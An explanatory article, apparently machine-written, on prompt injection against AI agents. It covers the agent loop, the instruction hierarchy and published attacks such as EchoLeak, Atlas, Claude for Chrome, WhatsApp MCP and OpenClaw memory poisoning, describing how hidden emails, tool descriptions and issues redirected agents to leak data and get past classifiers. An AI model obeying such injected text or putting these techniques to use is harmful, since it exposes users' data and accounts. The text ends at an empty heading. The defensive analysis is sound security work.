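# Prompt injection and why an agent in production cannot be assumed to behave as intended

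## What agents are and what prompt injection is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call, such as a web search, a mailbox or a computer's command line, and acts on the results. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A chatbot without tools may only give a silly answer as a result, but an agent can carry out the instructions with whatever access its user gave it.

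For years people used "agent" to mean many different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on a short one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used nearly the same words at its developer conference in May 2025. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the same loop in more detail: software prompts a model, acts on the output (for instance, by calling a function the model has selected) and includes the result in the next prompt.

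### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), published by OpenAI, explains in detail how the company's shipped coding agent, Codex, handles a request. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's message with much other text. The result is the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request that software carries out. For example, the model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a few lines that name a tool and specify what to do with it, and the harness opens the file. The harness then adds the tool's output to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no further tool calls.

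In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software to readers. The model outputs a command that prints the README, the harness runs it, and the file's text enters the context after the user's request. No step in the cycle Bolin describes checks who wrote the README.

The context also accumulates. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so text that a tool returned at the third step is normally still in the prompt at the fortieth. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. A page that the agent read an hour ago may therefore still affect what it does now, whether the page remains in the context word for word or in condensed form.

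The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In NIST's example, the developer tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. Codex starts with definitions of its tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to, guidance on when to ask the user for permission, and any standing preferences the user has set. Software enforces some of these limits. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. An operator cannot tell from the system prompt which restrictions the software would enforce if the model ignored them.

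### Whose instructions count

An agent's context mixes text from several parties, some with more authority than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Neither developers nor users can change the rules at the top level. In Bolin's account of Codex, each piece of the prompt has a label, and the labels have a matching order of priority: system, then developer, then user, then the model's own earlier messages.

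Tool results have less authority than any of the people involved. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the rule from the first version of the spec, published in 2024. The model should assume that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and should treat any instructions inside them "as information rather than instructions". So an agent that reads an email containing an order should be able to report the order but should not obey it. The rule is right, but it only describes what the model ought to do, and OpenAI has to train the model to follow it.

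Intended behaviour is what the developer and user have authorised the agent to do, within the limits they set. A user who asks for a summary of the morning's mail has authorised the agent to read the mail but not to forward any. Many cases are less clear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that people leave instructions underspecified, and that an agent has to fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Nobody lists every permitted action in advance, so people can disagree afterwards about whether an action was authorised.

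Untrusted content is text in the agent's context that neither the developer nor the user wrote or vouched for, such as a web page, an incoming email or a stranger's README. Almost all of it is harmless, and reading it is much of what an agent is for. An agent is in production when it is in real use, with real data, permissions and outsiders. Anyone who knows the user's email address can then add to the context by sending an email, whereas during a test the testers write or choose the untrusted content.

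### Direct and indirect injection

The first public demonstrations did not involve an agent. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained an order to output a taunt instead. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the passage might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) described the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name "prompt injection". Within the week, a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and Twitter users soon got it to recite its own instructions and threaten the president.

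Others had seen the problem earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, got an acknowledgement within half an hour, and disclosed it publicly only on 22 September. The phrase also predates the September post. Willison (2025) credited it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack".

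Goodside's examples and the attacks on the Twitter bot are direct prompt injection, in which the attacker uses the application like any other user and types text that overrides the developer's instructions. A user has some authority over an assistant, but not the authority to cancel limits that the developer set.

Indirect prompt injection arrives through content the agent reads while working, rather than through the user's message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to approve it for interview, although the candidate had no access to the recruiter's system. According to NIST, the attacker needs "resource control", the ability to change a document, web page or other source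 that the model will take in. NIST adds that the person harmed is often the application's own user.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. They point out that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. In an indirect attack, the attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. Images can also carry injected instructions, and a short first instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The harms they identify include data theft, fraud, false summaries, loss of service, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next. Their demonstrations worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications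 they had built themselves. Text on a web page could affect Bing Chat even when a human reader could not see it.

Those systems are more than three years old, so the paper's results don't show how often an attack on a current agent would succeed. The taxonomy is less dated. The paper also anticipated today's agents by observing that an attacker might not need to script an attack in detail, because a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps itself.

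Prompt injection can also happen without an attacker. *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts (Willison, 2025), includes a case from June 2024 in which a developer built a demonstration chatbot that used the documentation for Willison's software to answer questions. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had found no good match for the question and had returned the closest one, a passage of release notes containing a sample prompt about a gerbil. The model treated the sample as an instruction. A developer who looked only at the system prompt and the question could not have explained the answer.

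### Jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as synonyms, but in jailbreaking the user attacks the model's own rules, usually to get material its maker trained it to withhold. Willison argued in a March 2024 post that an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

The distinction matters in practice because an injection, unlike most jailbreaks, often asks for nothing objectionable in itself. Willison imagines an email to a personal assistant program asking it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. This would be ordinary office work if the user had asked for it, and is an attack only because someone else did. A filter trained on jailbreak attempts looks for forbidden subjects and could let the email through, so Willison warned developers against buying one to protect against injection.

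Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Developers put some safety rules in the system prompt, and a user can override those by direct injection. An outsider can also place a jailbreak inside a document to make the model less likely to resist the instructions that follow. NIST differs slightly from Willison in classifying both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as kinds of "direct prompting attack". For someone investigating an agent's odd behaviour, the useful question is whose instruction the agent followed and whether that person had the right to give it.

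### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack that websites have faced for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, which may delete a table or expose its contents.

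Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with a placeholder for the username and pass the username to the database separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains. This keeps commands and data separate, so programmers do not have to guess what attackers will type.

In September 2022 Willison hoped that model makers would offer a parameterised prompt, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such slots, but text injected into the data slot still worked on it. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to having no reliable way to beat it, unlike SQL injection. By April 2023 Willison thought a parameterised prompt was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the design of language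 models at the time.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because of how a model receives its input. Codex sends OpenAI's servers a list of labelled items, but the server turns the list into one prompt, which becomes a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works on. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, said in December 2025 that there is no data or instruction inside the model, only a prediction of the next token from the text so far, and that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

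David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with extensive privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Anyone who connects one to tools should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

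Developers can train models to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions, and can mark outside text as data. David C lists both methods and accepts that such techniques make injection harder. An agent may well ignore nearly every injected instruction it meets, but it lacks the guarantee a parameterised query provides, that no input will be treated as a command. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed the product's training and safeguards in a statement that Willison reproduces, and still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

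The operator of a website can tell from a parameterised query how the database will treat a username that nobody has typed yet. The operator of an agent has to infer how it will behave from a system prompt, a list of tools and test results, which record what the agent did with text that testers supplied. NIST cautions that such evaluations may miss weaknesses open to attackers with more time, resources or luck, and that they describe a system at one moment. A deployed agent can also go wrong without an injection. The surrounding software may have a bug, or the model may be misaligned, meaning that its own dispositions, rather than an attacker's instructions, lead to harmful or unauthorised behaviour.

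## How text from outside becomes a tool call

Suppose the owner of a small firm uses an email assistant that can read, send, forward and delete messages, look people up in an address book, and save notes for later sessions. The owner asks it to summarise the overnight mail, put anything urgent first, and send a copy of the summary to a colleague, Maria. One of the twelve new messages is from a stranger and reads like a routine enquiry, but it contains an instruction to the assistant to forward a recent invoice to an outside address.

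### From the mailbox to the mail server

The assistant first calls the tool that fetches new mail. This is the right call, because it must read the messages to summarise them, but it also brings in the stranger's text. The harness adds all twelve messages to the context, which then contains the following.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Label | Authority to give instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
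| Standing instructions and descriptions of the tools | The developer | System or developer | Yes |
| The request for a summary and a copy to Maria | The owner | User | Yes, within the developer's limits |
| The call that fetched the mail | The model | Assistant | None |
| Eleven ordinary messages | Clients, suppliers, Maria, the bank | Tool | None |
| One message with an instruction in it | The stranger | Tool | None |

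The twelve messages share one label because it records that a tool returned the text, but not who wrote it. A request from the stranger therefore has the same standing as one from Maria. Finer labels might help, but *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five privilege levels in training, and it is unclear whether they could handle arbitrarily many.

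The model now has to choose its next step. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, write the choice like this:

aₜ ~ π( · | T, C, Hₜ), where Hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

T is the user's task, C is the set of tool descriptions, and Hₜ is the history so far, which pairs each earlier action a with its output o. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to every possible next action. An action can be a tool call, which consists of a tool and its arguments, such as a recipient's address. The stranger cannot change T or C, but wrote part of o₁, and every later action depends on o₁. The injection works if it moves enough probability from the expected action to the one the stranger wants. Since the model normally samples from these probabilities, an agent that leaks data on one run may summarize the same mailbox without a leak on the next.

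The assistant is expected to make a call that sends the summary to Maria at the address in the address book, then report to the owner and stop. If the injection succeeds, the model also produces a call that names the forwarding tool, the invoice and the outside address. This call has the same format as one the owner wanted.

So far the model has only produced text. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's tool call as a proposal, which the software could still refuse to carry out. In the simplest agent the paper tests, the software runs whatever the model selects. An assistant built that way sends the mail server a valid request from the owner's account, and the server forwards the invoice. Sean Park, a researcher at a security vendor, explains in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that conventional monitoring has nothing to flag because the agent uses its own credentials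 and approved tools at every step, so the audit log shows routine operations. The assistant may then write a good summary, and the owner would have no reason to suspect anything.

### Why labels and training do not end obedience

The model's provider inserts the labels as special tokens that mark where each message starts and what kind it is. The writer of an email does not control them. But the labels are part of the same sequence of tokens as everything else, and they affect the model's behaviour only as far as the model has been trained to respond to them.

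In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's system prompt. To teach a model an order of priority like the one Codex's labels follow, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of generated example. In the first kind, the lower-level instruction fits the higher-level one. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In the second kind, the lower-level instruction does not fit, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. For web browsing and tool use, they assumed that every instruction in the results was of the second kind.

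Training a model never to follow lower-level text would be easier, but Wallace and colleagues rejected this as a general rule because it would greatly damage the model's ability to follow instructions. An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions even in tool results. To install a program, it has to follow the steps in the installation guide, and the owner of the mailbox might tell it to "do whatever Maria asks for in her email". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool outputs have no authority by default, but a user or developer can delegate some to them. The model then has to judge how far the delegation goes. It presumably covers Maria's request for last month's figures, but perhaps not a request for the owner's password.

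A hierarchy also has to deal with instructions that contradict nothing. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, define the hierarchy with sets. Start with B₀, all possible responses. Go through the roles from highest to lowest, and let Cᵢ be the responses acceptable to role i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

This formula settles contradictions. If the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user. The stranger's instruction contradicts nothing, because the assistant can both send Maria the summary and forward the invoice. Applied literally, the formula would therefore allow the forward. Wallace and colleagues prevent this by also telling the model to ignore instructions that are merely unrelated to the task, and the Model Spec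 prevents it by giving tool outputs no authority. Under either approach, the model has to learn that an action nobody prohibited may still be unauthorised, which is harder to train and grade than a ban on a word.

Training helps. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning while a second model kept generating new attacks against the latest version. Paid human testers, who could refine their attacks as they went, broke the hierarchy on 11.7% of the tasks they attempted, down from 36.2% before the training. Only 0.4% of their attempts on the trained model succeeded, but they made about 52 attempts per task.

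*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that four open models internally represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. The researchers measured this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role a piece of text has. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role labels, so that only the label differed. They then took messages from real users and labelled them as tool output. If the label determined how the models represented the text, the probes should have put the probability of "user" near zero. They put it between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never passed 20%.

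How much a command registers as a user's also affects what the agent does. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least like a user's and 70% when it registered most like one. They conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks similar to those in their training, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar wording. Their probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so these findings may not hold for the largest models.

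Presenting untrusted text as a tool result, the label with the least authority, can make attacks more successful. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested this on seven models that were judging answers written by someone else. The researchers put the answer either in an ordinary message or in what looked like a tool result, and ran an automated search for text that would win an undeserved verdict. The tool label made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. The researchers suspect that models over-trust tool results because tools are often a source of truth in training. That explanation is a guess, and judging answers is a narrower job than running a mailbox. But over-trust is a plausible side effect of making agents useful, since they have to rely on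 tool results, such as address book entries, to complete their tasks.

### How an injection can redirect tool use

The forwarded invoice is the easiest kind of redirection to picture, because the assistant makes a call the task did not need. The stranger could also exploit the assistant without adding a call. The table shows five possibilities for the same request.

| Redirection | What the assistant should do | What it does instead |
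|---|---|---|
| New call | Send the summary and nothing else | Also forwards an invoice to an outsider |
| Wrong parameter | Send the summary to Maria's address in the address book | Sends it to an address from the stranger's message |
| Biased choice | Rank the messages by how urgent they are | Puts the stranger's sales offer at the top |
| Omitted action | Report the bank's fraud warning | Leaves the warning out |
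| Memory entry | Save nothing | Saves a note that makes it copy an outsider on next week's summary |

Wang and colleagues use the term parameter poisoning for cases where the agent takes the intended action but an attacker has determined one or more of its arguments. They built 144 test cases around banking, travel, workplace messaging and office tasks, and ran each with and without attacker-controlled content. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a call that the software executed. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 93% of cases with the model Qwen3.6-27B and in 58% with GPT-4o. Several defences aimed at injected instructions left the attack success rate for Qwen at around 70% or higher.

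These defences do badly partly because harmful text need not look like an instruction. A message might merely state that Maria has a new address. The Model Spec's rule that a model should treat tool outputs as information doesn't protect against this, because the false information itself causes the harm. This stretches the definition of prompt injection, but the result for the owner is the same, because an outsider has decided where the summary goes.

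A developer also cannot solve the problem by giving each source a fixed level of trust. The address in the stranger's message is the right one to use if the owner asks the assistant to reply to the stranger, but the message should have no influence on the address if the owner asks it to write to Maria. Wang and colleagues express this as a function A_T(r, f), which equals 1 if source r has the authority to establish fact f in task T, and 0 otherwise. They built a checker that works this out before each call, and it cut the attack success rate on Qwen to 9%. When they removed the check on the source's authority, the rate rose to 62.5%. When they kept that check but stopped adapting it to the task, successful attacks stayed rare, but the agent completed only 60% of harmless tasks, compared with 83% for the full checker. The researchers designed the cases to show this weakness, so the percentages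 don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

A biased choice may not change the list of calls. In the NCSC's example, a candidate hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's model does its normal job but reaches a different verdict. The judging experiments by Gros and Gleave test this directly. Their automated attacks often got a model to mark a wrong maths answer as correct, but rarely got one to prefer the attacker's text over a real answer when it could compare the two. The mailbox assistant might similarly be easier to sway when it decides whether a single message is urgent than when it ranks all twelve.

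Omissions are harder to notice because the log contains no call to look at. If an agent leaves a bank's warning out of its summary, an owner who reads only the summary won't learn that the bank sent one. One of the risks Shayoni and colleagues tested in network-management agents is unsafe dismissal of a security alert, in which the agent concludes from text in the alert or a related note that nothing needs doing.

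When an injection works through a memory entry, its cause and effect fall in different sessions. The assistant might read the stranger's message on Monday, save a note, and copy the outsider on a summary the following Monday. By then the message may be gone from the context, and someone who examined only the second session would see the note but not where it came from.

### Where the text gets in

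The obvious entry points are email, web pages, and documents such as contracts or job applications. Code repositories also contain text from many people, including issues, which are public bug reports and requests. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can file one.

Some entry points look internal. For agents that help run computer networks, Shayoni and colleagues list incident tickets, monitoring alerts, logs, chat messages and runbooks (written procedures for staff). A log that looks like machine output may include a line copied from a computer that an attacker controls. Someone may write in a chat message that a manager has approved a change when the approval system has no record of it. Park adds customer support tickets. Because a ticket contains ordinary prose, a firewall lets it through, and it sits harmlessly in a database until an agent reads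 it.

According to OpenAI's Model Spec, tool descriptions come in a system or developer message, so their label gives them more authority than the user's messages. If the developer has connected a tool from an outside supplier, the supplier may have written its description. Willison worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources.

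Memory and messages from other agents contain text that an agent has already handled. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in six coding agents, outside text can lose its untrusted label when one agent relays it to another or stores it as a task for later. So even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly could obey instructions from an outsider if the software around it had mislabelled them.

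### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, could write debugging information to any file the user named. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write usage statistics in a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for the debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

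Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had the user's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics file, but no way to indicate which one it was using. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe when someone granted the extra permission. An email assistant can become unsafe in the same way. While it can only read and summarise, a stranger's message can distort the summary. Once someone adds a tool for sending, the same message can cause the assistant to send out the owner's files.

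In today's terms, the Tymshare user supplied a bad parameter to a legitimate operation. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging file. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

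This remedy only partly works for agents. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging information, so they could attach the right capability to each. In an agent, the model's output depends on the whole context at once, so there are no separate lines to attach capabilities to. The assistant needs permission to send mail because the owner asked for a copy to go to Maria, and the model can use that permission for the stranger's request as easily as for the owner's. This is why David C of the NCSC considers language models inherently confusable. A capability to send mail only to Maria would stop the forwarded invoice, but the assistant could still leave out the bank's warning.

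### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. If an agent reads no untrusted content, an outsider cannot instruct it, and if it cannot send anything out, the attacker cannot receive the data.

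The email assistant meets all three conditions with access to a mailbox alone. Other agents meet them gradually as a user adds tools, such as one for company files and another for web searches. A single tool can also meet all three. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that could read issues from strangers, read private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

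An agent meets the third condition, a way to send data out, if it can make any web request, even one that loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the data. It can also show the user a link that sends the data when clicked. Removing the assistant's send and forward tools would therefore not be enough if its summaries could display images from the web. Willison reports that vendors have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the route the data takes out, but a user who combines tools from several suppliers has no vendor to do this.

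When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in web pages, all but one of the models they tested followed them at most 2% of the time. Willison's June 2025 claim that an attacker could "easily" exploit an agent with all three features of the trifecta now looks too strong as a general claim. An operator can still use the trifecta to identify agents from which an outsider could steal data, without knowing how likely a particular attack is to succeed.

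It also applies only to theft. Park describes an attack in which a support ticket causes an agent to encrypt every customer's email address in a database with a key that only the attacker has. The agent needs to read the ticket and have permission to change the database, but it does not need to send anything out. An email assistant with no outside connection except incoming mail could still delete the bank's warning because a stranger told it to.

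## Published attacks on deployed agents

The small firm's email assistant is an invented example, but security researchers have redirected shipped products in much the same way. In a demonstrated attack, researchers show that a technique works on a real product without harming a real victim. They usually tell the vendor privately and publish later, ideally after a fix. Some flaws also receive a severity score out of ten and a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

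### Messages that anyone can send

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can get text into its context by sending one of them an email. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak data. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

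The attack is "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, and its search happened to retrieve the attacker's email. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive data from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

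Microsoft had several safeguards. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, a filter removed external links, and a browser rule limited where images could load from. Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email. Aim Labs got past all of these. Ravia thinks such an email is inherently hard to detect because its instructions could easily be meant for the recipient.

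Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. By this standard, an email from outside an organisation should not influence how the model uses data from inside it. The term describes EchoLeak well, but the rule would be hard to enforce, as would any fixed level of trust, because an assistant answering a customer's email about an order has to consult the firm's records.

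Microsoft gave the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711 and, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports, a severity score of 9.3. Customers did not need to do anything, and Microsoft said that none were affected, though the public accounts don't explain how it established this. It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email.

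Browser agents are exposed to more kinds of message because they work in a browser where the user is already signed in to other services. In March 2026 the security company Zenity Labs disclosed attacks on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. In one attack, once the user had accepted a calendar invitation, Comet could search folders on the user's computer, read files and send their contents out, according to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*. In another, Comet changed settings or extracted secrets in the password manager 1Password, which the user had left unlocked. The attack did not require a flaw in 1Password. Perplexity learned of the problems in October 2025 and issued a fix in February 2026.

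OpenAI's browser, Atlas, has tighter restrictions. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls it the most hardened agentic browser Zenity had tested, then describes two successful attacks on it. Both began with a comment that the researchers had planted under a popular post on X. The user asked Atlas to do something harmless, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. In one attack, Atlas then sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account to their contacts. In the other, it filled a basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

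Atlas could not complete the purchase itself, because OpenAI had set a firm limit on the final purchase button and Zenity never got past it. The limit covered only that way of buying, so Atlas could still ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. Most of Atlas's other defences were classifiers, which flag pages or actions that look suspicious, and Zenity found ways to get past them.

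Zenity published the Atlas attacks in August 2026 alongside one on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic that some sources call Claude in Chrome. The Claude attack closely resembles the invented mailbox. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a user who asks Claude to summarise the latest emails, one of which contains hidden instructions. Zenity showed that an attacker could then receive the inbox's contents and access every file in the user's Google Drive. Claude could also watch the inbox for verification codes and pass them on, which let the attacker take over accounts on Slack and X.

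### Tools and extensions that the user installs

An attacker can also reach an agent through software that the user has added, such as an MCP server, a program that supplies tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025), Invariant Labs connected an agent in the code editor Cursor to two MCP servers. One was a trustworthy server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a fact of the day.

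The fact tool's description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent never had to call the fact tool, because the description was already in its context. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message for the user, the message went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history included. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the server only supplied text.

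The user had two chances to object, but neither offered much protection. The malicious server showed a harmless description at first, then changed it after the user had approved the server. Invariant Labs found that the programs that run such agents do not tell users about these changes. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message before sending it, but the confirmation box showed a phone number instead of a contact's name and did not display the part of the message that contained the chat history.

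Two days later Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. The researchers found this slightly harder and suggested it might be because training on an instruction hierarchy leads models to give tool outputs less weight than tool descriptions. That would fit the order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec.

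In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start preset tasks in Claude for Chrome by faking the user's click (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of the nine preset tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The other extension had to be able to run scripts on Claude's website, and Anthropic's extension did not check whether a person had really clicked. By default, Claude still asks for approval before it reads anything, but if the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on.

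This is an unusual kind of injection, if it is one at all, because Anthropic wrote the prompt for each task and the attacker only chooses which one to start. Manifold classifies it as indirect prompt injection, but the flaw is in the extension and appears whichever Claude model the user selects. Better training would be unlikely to help, because the model receives a normal request that seems to come from its user. Manifold's result is narrower than Zenity's. Manifold showed that an outsider could start the task, but did not show that the outsider could receive the user's mail.

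Earlier flaws in the same extension gave attackers more freedom. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, an attacker could once send prompts to Claude as soon as the user loaded a malicious web page. Anthropic fixed its part of that problem in January 2026. In April, the browser security company LayerX found that another extension could send Claude any prompt, even if the user had given that extension no permissions. Anthropic's response included the restriction to nine preset tasks. Each fix limited attackers further, but a user who installed the extension in January and assumed that only they could instruct it would have been wrong for at least the next six months.

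### Text in code repositories

Coding agents often hold passwords or keys for the project they work on, and some run automatically whenever someone files an issue or proposes a change. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Aikido Security disclosed a weakness in such set-ups in December 2025. Aikido's Rein Daelman demonstrated it on the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An issue with hidden instructions caused the agent to run commands that exposed the repository's keys for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google patched the problem within four days.

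The agent was vulnerable because its developers' software inserted text from issues and proposed changes directly into its prompt. This gave the stranger's words more authority than they would have had in a tool result.

Coding agents that work alongside a developer usually ask before running a command, unless the developer or vendor considers it safe. In 2025 Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run malicious content without asking if it was inside a permitted command. Anthropic fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-54795, severity score 8.7) in version 1.0.20. In October 2025 Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits reported a similar problem with agents that checked a command's name but not its arguments, so a command on the safe list could run almost anything if given the right arguments.

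Both findings concern the approval step, so an attacker would still need a way to get the model to propose the command, such as an injection in a repository. A developer who relied on the approval step would have expected to be asked before anything dangerous ran.

### Memory

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported an attack on the memory of OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps long-term notes about its user in files. The attacker sends a single email and cannot see the agent's response or try again. The attacker knows roughly how such agents work, but not which model this one uses or what it already remembers.

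The researchers set the attacker three goals: make the agent save a false fact or preference, keep the agent from revealing this in its reply to the user, and have the false memory change what the agent does in a later session. They tested this by running a real mail server and filling inboxes with ordinary messages and one malicious one. They also trained a language model to write the malicious emails, letting it practise on their own copy of a similar agent.

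The attack succeeded from start to finish 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, on 56 test cases held out of training. It succeeded 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other personal agents and remained effective against several defences. But none of the seven older attack methods the researchers tried, some of them hand-written, succeeded reliably. A well-prepared attacker might achieve the high rates, but most malicious emails would presumably do much worse.

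Personal agents also check mail on a schedule, when the user may be away, and may send a notification only if a condition the user has set is met. The user might then see no reply at all. Zhang and colleagues assume that users do not watch the agent's tool calls or routinely inspect its memory, which seems right for most people. OpenClaw's memory files are readable text, though, so a user who did look could find the false entry. Memory stored in a database is harder to check.

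### Legitimate access and little to notice

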